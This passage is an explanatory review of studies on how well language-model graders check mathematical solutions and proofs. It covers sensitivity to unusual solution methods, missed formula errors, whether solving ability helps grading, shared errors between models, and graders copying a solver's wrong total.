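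Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a different reservation in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman argues that mathematicians come to understand a claim by trying to refute it. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't, and a certificate doesn't provide that experience. This is a good reason to keep reading proofs, but it doesn't make Lean's checks less accurate.

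## Can a model grader check a line of algebra or a choice of formula?

School algebra is a good test of a model grader because a computer program can decide whether each line follows from the one before it. Researchers therefore can't blame disagreements on vague marking standards. Mazdarani and Toxtli built such a test from equations like 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The three open models they tried graded ordinary solutions well but rejected most valid solutions that took an unusual route.

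### The same equation solved in an unusual way

A program generates each equation from whole numbers between −10 and 10 and writes a correct solution, a wrong one, and a "tricky" one that has a faulty step but ends with the right answer. Each of these comes in a usual and an unusual form. This is a correct solution in an unusual form:

- Step 0: 4x + 7 = 2x − 5
- Step 1: 8x + 14 = 4x − 10
- Step 2: 4x = −24
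- Step 3: x = −6

Step 1 doubles both sides, which is pointless but valid. In the wrong and tricky versions, step 2 is 4x = −22.

The study uses six kinds of unusual move. Four never change the equation's roots: adding the same term to both sides, moving terms to the right-hand side, and multiplying or dividing by a nonzero number. The other two, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression that contains x, can introduce false roots. A solution that uses either of these counts as valid only if it tests every root in the original equation and discards the false ones.

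The graders were GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Phi-4-Reasoning from Microsoft, with between 14 and about 20 billion parameters each. Each graded 1,080 solutions in the usual form and 1,080 in the unusual form, with equal numbers of correct, wrong and tricky ones. In the table, "flawed" means wrong or tricky.

| Grader | Form | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | First failing step correct |
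|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | usual | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | unusual | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | usual | 94% | 17% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | unusual | 16% | 29% | 14% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | usual | 92% | 2% | 96% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | unusual | 15% | 12% | 20% |

The right-hand column covers all the solutions, including sound ones, for which the correct response is −1. Without the sound ones, scores on the unusual form are similar, at 13% to 24%. For a four-line solution like the one above, a random guess among the five possible responses would be right 20% of the time.

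### Template sensitivity

Mazdarani and Toxtli call the problem "template sensitivity", meaning the grader judges a solution by whether it follows a familiar pattern instead of whether each step is valid. They suggest the models often treat the first unfamiliar step as an error.

The scores for flawed solutions support this explanation. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 72% of the flawed solutions in the unusual form but identified the right step in only 24% of them, so most of its correct rejections marked the wrong step. A grader that marked the doubling in step 1 as an error would produce this pattern, because the real mistake is in step 2. However, the published results don't show which steps the models marked.

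Template sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. A grader that only penalised unfamiliar moves would accept fewer flawed solutions in the unusual form, but all three models accepted more. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 76% of the sound solutions and 72% of the flawed ones, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the solution was right. The three models' balanced accuracies on the unusual form work out at about 48%, 44% and 51%, where chance is 50%.

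Some features of the test could exaggerate the effect:

- A strict marker might object to squaring both sides or multiplying by an expression that contains x, even when the solver checks the roots afterwards. But these moves appear in only about a third of the unusual solutions. Even if GPT-OSS 20B rejected every sound solution that used them, it must also have rejected about 63% of the other sound ones. For the other two models, the figure is above 75%.
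- A response in the wrong format counts as a mistake, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. They can't explain Qwen3-14B's result, because it judged the final answer correctly on 90% of the same sound solutions.
- In the example above, step 2 subtracts 4x and 14 at once, while the usual solution does one subtraction per step. If this is typical, bigger jumps between lines may account for part of the drop.

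The unusual working also made the graders less accurate at judging the final answer. A grader can check that answer without reading the working, by substituting x = −6 into the original equation. But Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on the final answers of correct solutions fell from 92% in the usual form to 56% in the unusual form, and on tricky solutions it fell from 99% to 57%. The corresponding drops were 26 and 29 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B, and 7 and 8 points for Qwen3-14B. A teacher who used such a grader would sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because the pupil had reached it in an unusual way.

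### Training on unusual solutions

Mazdarani and Toxtli then trained the models on labelled solutions, two-thirds of them in the unusual form. They also trained separate copies on 4,000 solutions with explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had improved. The table shows the results on the unusual form.

| Grader | Training | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | First failing step correct |
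|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27,000 labelled solutions | 23% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Gemini explanations | 95% | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27,000 labelled solutions | 58% | 12% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemini explanations | 86% | 80% | 37% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27,000 labelled solutions | 98% | 57% | 34% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Gemini explanations | 94% | 2% | 94% |

Only Phi-4-Reasoning with the Gemini explanations became good at grading unusual solutions, and it still graded usual ones well. Qwen3-14B with the same explanations mainly made fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. Taking a majority vote over seven responses raised the first-error score of Qwen3-14B trained on labels from 45% to 82%, but cut untrained GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on final answers from 76% to 32%.

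Even Phi-4-Reasoning's success may not extend to algebra in general. The training and test sets used different equations but the same six kinds of move, so the model may have learned only to accept those moves. Mazdarani and Toxtli recommend testing on moves the model has not seen in training. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

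Mazdarani and Toxtli did not test any of the strongest models available. Other studies suggest that stronger models are much more tolerant of unfamiliar work, but none of them uses deliberately odd algebra.

In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) had models grade real pupils' explanations from Eedi, a school maths platform. These vary a lot, so they are a reasonable test of how much variation a grader tolerates. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash accepted 94% of the sound explanations. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 68%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B accepted 55%.

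Gemini 3 Flash had a high acceptance rate, but it also caught 51 of 61 explanations in which flawed reasoning led to the right answer. For example, a pupil might work out (−8) − (−5) by saying that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is negative because the question contains negatives. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule fails for (−5) − (−8). Such cases made up only about 1.6% of answers, so a teacher would still get roughly four false alarms for every flawed explanation the model caught.

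*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests alternative solutions more directly, using 165 correct solutions that another model wrote to problems with known solutions. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, scored between 98 and 100 out of 100 on them. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because every solution in the set is correct and a grader that accepts everything would get full marks. MetaMath-7B, a small model that did no better than guessing at finding errors, also scored 98.

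Claude Opus 5.5 passed nearly all the sound solutions in Theron's test, but it was given the correct answer and explicitly told to accept other valid methods. Without that help, a frontier model might reject more sound solutions.

Pandit and colleagues tested two of the models from the linear-equation study on much harder work. On whole solutions to Olympiad problems, gpt-oss-20B had a balanced accuracy of 84% and Qwen3-14B had 75%, so their failure on doubled equations is unlikely to mean that they can't follow the algebra. They may have failed partly because they did less reasoning. Pandit and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, and when they switched gpt-oss-20B to its lowest, its Balanced F1 on individual steps fell from 71 to 60. Mazdarani and Toxtli don't report a reasoning setting.

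Naming the first error was harder for every model on the Olympiad solutions. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 54% for Qwen3-14B and 46% for gpt-oss-20B. The small model's score depended heavily on the form of the question, however, and rose to 66% when the model labelled every step and a program picked out the first one marked wrong.

### Right arithmetic, wrong quantity

The faulty step in the linear equations is a wrong calculation. A solver can also calculate correctly but work out the wrong quantity, for instance by using the formula for a circle's circumference when the question asks for its area. To catch this, the grader has to compare the step with the problem, because the mistake may be consistent with the line before it.

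Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Dual-Track CoT*, give several examples from a student project. In their system, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model proposes a step and another copy, the evaluator, gives it a score from 0 to 3 and a hint. A step with a score above 1 goes into the solution. A step with a lower score goes back for revision, although the system accepts it anyway after a fixed number of attempts. The students ran the system on 50 grade-school word problems and read all the results. The evaluator passed these mistakes:

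- The solver read 150% as 0.15 instead of 1.5.
- The solver correctly worked out the profits from jewellery and from gadgets, then subtracted one from the other. The question asked for the total.
- The solver used a wrong notion of average speed throughout a solution.
- The solver invented calendar years for a problem that gave only people's ages, then did consistent arithmetic with them.

Patil and colleagues conclude that the evaluator mainly checked local arithmetic and wording, and often missed that a step answered the wrong question. It also missed at least one arithmetic error, accepting 5 × 2/5 = 4.

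The evaluator sometimes caught a wrong quantity. In a problem about a 60-mile trip with two stops, the solver gave the distance between the stops as 60 − 45 = 15 miles. The evaluator scored this 0 and explained that the distance was 40 − 15 = 25 miles, and the solver corrected the step. In other problems, the evaluator marked down correct steps. The students don't report how often each happened. A small model's mistakes on 50 problems are also weak evidence about current commercial graders.

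*MisconceptDialogue* supplies an example from calculus, in which a model judged whether a simulated student had overcome a misconception. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) describes a student who applies integration by parts,

∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du,

with u = cos x and dv = x³ dx. This turns an integral containing x³ into one containing x⁴, which is harder. Choosing u = x³ would have lowered the power instead. The judge gave the student credit for applying the formula correctly, while the human annotators said that the student still had the original problem, a poor choice of parts.

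Both assessments are defensible because they use different criteria. Every line that follows from u = cos x can be valid, so a grader asked only for invalid steps should pass the work. A tutor needs to know whether the student can choose a useful method. The profit example is different because the solver's subtraction gives a wrong answer to the question.

### How common are formula errors?

Formula errors are common in models' solutions. *LEMMA* (2025), a project that trains models on their own mistakes, found that the most common errors were misread questions, confused formulas and wrong calculations. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), the most frequent detailed error category was the use of an inappropriate theorem. The researchers connect this with a broader difficulty, which is that models often fail to check whether a problem meets the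 conditions a theorem requires.

Newer models may make fewer such errors on routine work. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the errors were calculation slips. Wrong formulas and other conceptual errors were more common on harder problems and in gpt-oss-20b's answers.

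But those experts read only wrong answers. *EngTrace* also notes that a response can misstate the rule it uses, compute the right answer, and pass every check a program makes. Only a reader can confirm the rule, so checking formula choice would be one of the most useful jobs for a model grader if it were reliable.

A grader can check the formula separately from the values and the arithmetic. The medical-calculation study *From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives its judge a reference containing the correct formula, the values from the patient's notes and the computed result. The judge compares each part with the solver's work. A formula error means that the solver chose a formula that doesn't fit the case or altered the right one, for example by leaving out a term. Taking the wrong weight from the notes or multiplying incorrectly is a different kind of error. But the reference supplies the right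 formula, so the judge doesn't have to decide which one the case calls for.

Splitting the task also helped in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025). A single judge that assessed the whole solution agreed poorly with human labels. A set of five judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty reasoning, reached an F1 score of 0.93. That score comes from only 80 solutions, which the team used while developing the judges, so it may be too high.

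### Which errors do graders miss most?

*PRMBench* has the most useful breakdown by error type. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o plant eight kinds of error in correct solutions to competition problems, and tested whether graders could find the faulty steps. The table shows the average scores of four commercial models and the scores of human volunteers. The score combines performance on sound and faulty steps, and 100 is perfect.

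| Planted error | Commercial models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition or assumption | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Circular reasoning | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Unnecessary step | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Statement altered subtly to make it false | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Contradiction between steps | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 70.7 | 86.1 |
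| Statement that contradicts established facts | 72.4 | 84.8 |

Missing conditions were the hardest errors for the models to spot. This is worrying because they were also the most common flaw that Mang and colleagues found in solutions with right answers. Humans found missing conditions about as easy to spot as most other errors, so the difficulty seems particular to the models.

The error type closest to a wrong formula is using a rule where it doesn't apply, and the models did about as well on it as on plain false statements. On this evidence, formula errors are not unusually hard to catch. But a planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, because the rest of the solution was written using the right rule. A solver who misunderstands the problem usually writes a solution that is consistent with the misunderstanding. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are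 also old.

Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProJudge*, used natural errors. Six experts labelled the steps of solutions to science and maths problems, and models then had to judge each step and name the type of any error. GPT-4o named the type correctly for these shares of the errors:

| Type of error | Named correctly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53% |
| Numerical calculation | 41% |
| Misunderstood question | 30% |
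| Symbolic calculation | 27% |
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 16% |
| Misread picture | 10% |

Wrong formulas probably count mostly as knowledge errors, a category where GPT-4o did badly. The category scores don't show how many errors it missed, because a grader can recognise that a step is wrong but put the error in the wrong category. GPT-4o judged 85% of all steps correctly, but only 21.6% of the steps were faulty, so a grader that marked every step correct would have scored about 78%.

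Models also seem to overuse some categories. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) asked language models to identify why pupils were struggling in tutoring conversations. Whatever the correct category was, the models' most common mistake was to choose "conceptual gap". They chose it even in 35% of the conversations that didn't contain enough evidence for any diagnosis. Several models shared this bias, so their agreement with one another didn't make the diagnosis more reliable. A breakdown of errors sorted by models could easily overstate the number of conceptual errors.

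The type of error also affects where a grader places it. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school word problems. Without a reference solution, GPT-4o correctly named the first faulty step in 54% of them, while random guessing scored 18%. On harder competition problems, it did so in 39%, against 10% for guessing. The models tended to name a step well after the real error when the solver had misunderstood the question, and slightly before it when the solution had a missing or extra variable. They showed neither tendency with calculation and unit-conversion errors.

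The grader probably flags misread questions late because the step where a solver decides to find a difference instead of a total may contain no false equation. The mistake becomes obvious only when a later number doesn't fit the question. A tutor that relied on the grader would then send the pupil back to the wrong line.

None of these studies measures how often a current frontier model accepts each type of error that solvers naturally make. The evidence on formula choice is especially thin: a few examples, a planted-error test on older models, and scores for how well models name errors rather than detect them. One reason for these gaps, according to Ospanov and colleagues, is that most datasets collect whatever mistakes solvers happen to make, so researchers have little control over the mix of errors and can't easily tell which types a grader can detect.

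### A test that would settle the question

A better test would extend the paired design of the linear-equation study to formulas. For example, it could use a problem about finding the average speed for a whole trip when a cyclist rides 60 km at 30 km/h and then rides back at 60 km/h. The grader would see one of four solutions.

| Version | Working | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 120 km ÷ 3 h = 40 km/h | yes |
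| Unusual method | 2 ÷ (1/30 + 1/60) = 40 km/h | yes |
| Calculation slip | 2 h + 1 h = 4 h, so 120 km ÷ 4 h = 30 km/h | no |
| Wrong formula | (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45 km/h | no |

Comparing the two sound versions would measure template sensitivity, and comparing the two flawed versions would show whether wrong formulas are harder for the grader to catch than slips. The test could add versions with a missing condition, a wrong unit or a misread question. Some problems should use numbers for which the wrong rule still gives the right answer, as with (−8) − (−5), so that the grader can't rely on the final answer.

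Researchers could take some of the wrong methods from *MalruleLib* (2026), a library of common misconceptions written as programs. Each program produces the steps a pupil with that misconception would write. One misconception is that 0.29 is greater than 0.3 because 29 is greater than 3. Since the program applies a known wrong rule, the researchers would know which step is at fault. Experts would still need to check a sample, and errors from real solvers should form a separate part of the test.

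The graders should include current frontier models, each run at a stated reasoning setting, with and without a reference solution. About 200 solutions of each type would usually be enough to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one. A grader that catches the 4-hour slip but accepts 45 km/h can check arithmetic but not the choice of formula. A grader that rejects 2 ÷ (1/30 + 1/60) has the same problem with formulas that the small models had with doubled equations.

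## Does a grader need to be able to solve the problem?

A grader that would itself average the two speeds in the cycling problem will probably pass the 45 km/h solution. A grader that can't solve a problem is also likely to miss omissions, such as the proof o3 left out when it declared 5x the only function with a certain property. If a grader had solved that problem, it would have found that the missing proof was the hard part, but otherwise it might find nothing wrong.

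The opposite view is that a weaker model can grade a stronger one because checking is easier than solving. How much easier depends on the task. A completed Sudoku takes far less work to check than to produce, but checking a historical date takes the same knowledge as supplying it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine tasks. Discarding the answers that a grader rejected raised accuracy more on grade-school and competition maths than on tests of factual knowledge, which suggests that maths is closer to the Sudoku case. But they judged solutions by their final answers, so the finding may not extend to proofs.

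### Finding an error and confirming one

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, deliberately chose weak graders, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the grader. The graders had no reference solutions. The team's system, OSVerify, splits grading into two jobs:

1. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then splits it into two parts and looks at each, then splits those parts again. It always has the full solution in view.
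2. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times per error.

The system rejects a solution if the validator labels any single error as serious often enough. Nie and colleagues set the required frequency so that the system would reject at most 5% of sound solutions.

gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging a specific error than a whole solution. On research-level problems, its scores separated good from bad at 0.90 for proposed errors and 0.68 for whole solutions, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the flawed research-level solutions, while a vote among 16 verdicts on the whole solution rejected 35.9%. On *Hard2Verify*, OSVerify rejected 84.7% and the vote rejected 69.2%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each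 threshold using the same solutions it tested on. The gain was even larger on problems from the Putnam, a university competition, but the sound solutions there were official ones and the flawed ones came from models, so the grader may have picked up on the difference in style.

So a weak grader can be useful on problems it can't solve. It still passed 42% of the flawed research-level solutions, and the validator can only confirm errors that the proposer has flagged. Nie and colleagues say the validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer on *Hard2Verify*. Knowing how to solve the problem should also help most with finding errors.

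Using frontier models instead of the weak ones, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team reviewed. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, although the papers' main results still held after correction.

A reference solution or a better prompt can make up for some of a grader's lack of ability. The cheap models that Grayzel tested had a reference solution, so they did not have to find one. Naik and colleagues found a gap of only about 10 percentage points in balanced accuracy between the smallest and largest graders, and better prompts closed much of it.

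### Solving and grading university-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* tests models at both solving problems and grading proofs. Its solving test has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its grading test, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs with expert annotations. The researchers ran a grader several times on each candidate proof and dropped those that were trivial to judge, so the models would probably score higher on an unfiltered set.

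The experts, who had PhD-level training, marked fatal errors separately from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One proof tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 contains a fatal error, because the proof has shown that the shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, but it never shows that one exists. The same reasoning would imply that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because for any n greater than 1, n² is greater still, so only 1 could be the largest.

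The experts kept reading after a recoverable error, because a harmless slip often comes before a serious one. But a proof counts as sound only if it has no errors, recoverable or not. Passing a proof with one misplaced sign therefore counts as a false acceptance, even if the argument works.

The table shows four of the graders. The benchmark's own trained grader marked the solving test, and it accepts a proof only if all eight of its passes agree.

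| Model | Undergraduate problems solved | Doctoral problems solved | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

A model that solves undergraduate problems well can still be a poor grader. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best solver of these problems, yet it passed more than 60% of the flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120b passed about the same share, although it solved only a third as many undergraduate problems as Opus and almost none of the doctoral ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was no better than Opus at solving problems but rejected nearly twice as many flawed proofs.

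### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader can also reject a flawed proof for a mistaken reason. If it rejected the circle proof because of a valid formula in step 2, the verdict would be right, but the solver would go and fix the wrong step. To detect this, *AdvancedMathBench* uses a meta-verifier, a model that compares the grader's explanation with the expert's account of the error. When the proof is flawed, it awards:

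- 1 if the grader found every error up to and including the first fatal one and raised no significant false alarm;
- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed a recoverable one or added a minor false alarm;
- 0.5 if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error or buried it among false alarms;
- 0 if it passed the proof.

The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, is one of the weakest graders in the table. It still agreed with experts on 96.7% of these comparisons, because it only has to check whether two explanations match, not find the error itself.

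Marking the graders' reasons lowers their average true negative rate by 12.3 points, from 57.5% to 45.2%. That drop understates how often the reasons were imperfect, because a rejection for the wrong reason still earns half a mark. If each imperfect explanation loses at most half a mark, the graders must have given at least 24.6 of them per 100 flawed proofs. That is about 43% of the flawed proofs they rejected, though some of the imperfections were small, such as overlooking a recoverable slip.

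GPT-5.5-xhigh fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so by the same calculation at least about half of its correct rejections had an imperfect explanation. Opus fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%. It rarely rejected a proof, but when it did so correctly, it usually gave the right reason. Opus may have a high threshold for rejecting a proof, and stricter instructions might then help. It may also have noticed some recoverable slips and, reasonably, not counted them as errors. We can't tell from the scores whether either explanation is right or Opus just didn't see the flaws.

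### What strong solvers miss

The researchers also sorted the flaws in the proofs that two graders had wrongly accepted. Intern-S2-Preview-35B is a much weaker solver than GPT-5.5-xhigh.

| Flaw in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Missing case or derivation | 14 | 45 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
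| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Other | 10 | 27 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

The stronger solver missed fewer than half as many flaws as the weaker one, but for both graders, 58% of the missed flaws were cases where the solution left something out (the top two rows). This fits the idea that absent steps are hard to notice. Wrong references to earlier steps, which make up about a tenth of GPT-5.5's false acceptances, look like recoverable slips and may be harmless.

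GPT-5.5's own failed proofs had different faults. Of 94 failures, 41 came from a bad start, most often because it misjudged whether the statement was true, and only 14 came from a leap or an incomplete argument. The researchers conclude that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it in someone else's. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because leaps may be the most common flaw in the proofs it graded. A detection rate for each kind of flaw would be stronger evidence.

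GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance about routine steps that mathematicians usually leave out. Intern-S2 rejected only 17.

Better solvers tended to be stricter graders, rejecting more flawed proofs but also more sound ones. The two tests share 31 doctoral-level problems, on which the researchers compared how 11 entries (ten models, one at two settings) ranked at solving and at grading. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Solving had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting flawed proofs when reasons were marked, −0.49 with accepting sound proofs, and only 0.21 with Balanced F1.

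Better solvers tended to reject more proofs, both sound and flawed. GPT-5.5-xhigh solved 62.1% of the shared problems but rejected almost half of the sound proofs, and its two rates averaged 58%. gpt-oss-120b solved only 5.7% of the problems, but its rates averaged 64%. These figures are rough because there were only 91 proofs to grade, but they don't support choosing a grader by its solving score alone.

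### Solving a problem and finding the first error in it

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested whether a model grades better on the problems it can solve, which a comparison between models can't reveal. Their paper, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, used GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old. Each model tried to solve 800 problems from the two easier sets of *ProcessBench* and, separately, to name the first faulty step, if any, in a given solution to each.

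| Model | Problems | Correct response when the model had solved the problem | Correct response when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Grade school | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5 | Grade school | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | Competition | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 | Competition | 70.5% | 24.6% |

The gaps are large, but they don't show that solving a problem helps a model to grade it. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a hard problem may be hard both to solve and to grade. The gaps could also arise if sound solutions were more common for the problems the model solved. On the competition problems, GPT-5 responded correctly to 87.4% of the sound solutions but only 7.4% of the flawed ones. Even if those two rates were the same whether or not GPT-5 had solved the problem, the gap in the bottom row would appear if 79% of the solutions were sound for problems it solved and about 21% for problems it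 didn't. Such a split is possible, since whoever wrote the solutions probably also did better on easy problems.

The scores on flawed solutions, between 4.7% and 10.0%, are suspiciously low. Random guessing scored 18% on the grade-school solutions that Srivatsa and colleagues used. Misnumbered steps may partly explain this. One solution for tan 315° contains the false claim that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 described this error but placed it in step 3, while the annotator had marked step 2.

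In another case, GPT-4 solved the problem but marked a later error instead of the first one. The problem describes the first 24 days of a 30-day month and then the next three, and asks how many good days are left. The solution calculates 30 − 24 = 6 remaining days, ignoring the next three, and the annotator marked this step as the first error. GPT-4 marked a later step, which counted three more good days when there were only two.

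Conversely, GPT-4 passed a correct solution to a problem it failed to solve, which was to find 1/a + 1/b given that a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42. The solution uses the identity for a sum of cubes to get ab = 43/3, then divides 7 by 43/3 to get 21/43. Each line is easy to check once it is written down. But GPT-4 passed 73% of the correct competition solutions, so this one verdict is weak evidence that it followed the algebra.

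### Do the grader and the solver make the same mistakes?

A grader can be stronger than the solver and still miss its mistakes. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 graded 48 proofs by the much weaker GPT-OSS. The proofs were for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and all 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 passed seven of them. The two models come from the same developer, so they may tend to overlook some of the same errors. The problems may also have been too hard for GPT-5.

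Outside mathematics, there is direct evidence that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Accurate models may agree partly because only the most tempting wrong answers still mislead them.

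A panel of models can still miss errors that all its members make. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions, and the researchers judged four of these to be genuine shared errors. In one, the models all followed the convention of giving an enthalpy per mole. The four errors affected only 2% of the questions, but comparing the panel's answers could not have revealed them.

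In experiments by Lu and colleagues, which included maths, models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family when grading. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Graders also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a grader that "thinks differently" from the solver. But a strong model's wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, where any grader would struggle, and this could explain some of the apparent leniency.

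Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They had a model choose between its own wrong solution and another model's right one, then replaced its own solution with a third model's wrong solution to the same problem. A model that favours its own work should choose the wrong solution more often when that solution is its own.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 11 models gave their own wrong solution an average probability of between 21% and 54%. For nine of them, this was not significantly higher than the probability they gave another model's wrong solution. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-32B, where it was 12 percentage points higher on only 24 problems, and Qwen2.5-72B, where it was 20 points higher on only 20 problems. Most of the apparent self-preference was poor judgement on problems the model had got wrong. This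 supports the view that a grader needs to be able to solve the problem, at least for these older models.

Studies of proofs also find little consistent favouritism by graders towards their own models' work. In *QEDBENCH*, only Gemini graded its own family's proofs more generously, and the difference was slight. The Claude, DeepSeek and GPT graders were very slightly harsher on theirs. In the ProofGrader study, o3 was too harsh on its own proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too generous to its own.

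Models have more trouble correcting their own mistakes while they are still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents the same planted error either as someone else's or as part of the model's own output. On grade-school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of the errors presented as someone else's and 65.5% of those presented as its own. It could evidently recognise many of the errors it left uncorrected. A grader that receives a finished solution as someone else's work may avoid this difficulty, even if the same model wrote it.

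### Separating ability, difficulty and authorship

Researchers could test whether solving ability matters by comparing graders that can solve different problems. Suppose grader A can solve problem 1 but not problem 2, and grader B can solve problem 2 but not problem 1. Both grade the same set of correct and flawed solutions to each problem. If solving ability helps, each should grade more accurately than the other on the problem it can solve. Neither the difficulty of a problem nor a grader's general strictness could produce that pattern. Researchers could first try this with the 31 shared problems in *AdvancedMathBench*, which every model tried to solve and for which every model graded the same 91 proofs. The meta-verifier's marks would help identify cases where a grader rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

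If graders do worse on problems they failed to solve, giving them reference solutions to those problems would help show why. If the disadvantage disappeared, the cause was probably the lack of a solution. If they still missed the flaws, the difficulty would be in reading the proof.

Shared mistakes need a different comparison. For a problem that the grader got wrong, it would grade three wrong solutions without knowing who wrote them:

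| Wrong solution | If the grader favours its own work | If it shares the solver's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | more likely to pass | more likely to pass |
| Another model's, with the same error | no more likely | more likely to pass |
| Another model's, with a different error | no more likely | no more likely |

These tests need experts to identify the errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models share, a partial substitute that needs no labels. If two models both accept a claim and both accept its negation, they must share at least one error. The count is only a minimum for the errors they share, because models with the same consistent misconception don't contradict themselves. For example, two models that always average the speeds would both answer 45 km/h however the question was worded.

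## Does the grader judge the solution or follow the solver?

A grader can pass a wrong answer even to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers to a question about the total cost of five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45. The answers were 115 and 295 dollars, both wrong. GPT-4 correctly worked out subtotals of 100, 90 and 90, but wrote that they add up to 295 and declared that answer correct. When given the question on its own, it correctly answered 280.

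GPT-4 can add three numbers, so it probably copied the total from the answer it was grading. If graders miss most errors by copying in this way, better instructions could prevent many false acceptances. If they miss errors because the maths is too hard for them, they need to be more capable or to have more help, such as a reference solution.

### Repeating an error or repairing the proof

Some graders approve a faulty inference after restating it without testing it. Suppose a solution concludes from a > b and c > d that a − c > b − d. The grader writes that subtracting the second inequality from the first gives a − c > b − d, so the step is correct. But the step fails when a = 5, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 0, because a − c is 2 and b − d is 4.

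Graders also supply a missing argument themselves and then give the solver credit for it. Suppose a solver claims that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but proves it only for even n. The grader correctly writes that if n is odd, then n² and n are both odd, so their sum is even. It then passes the proof, even though the solver never gave that argument.

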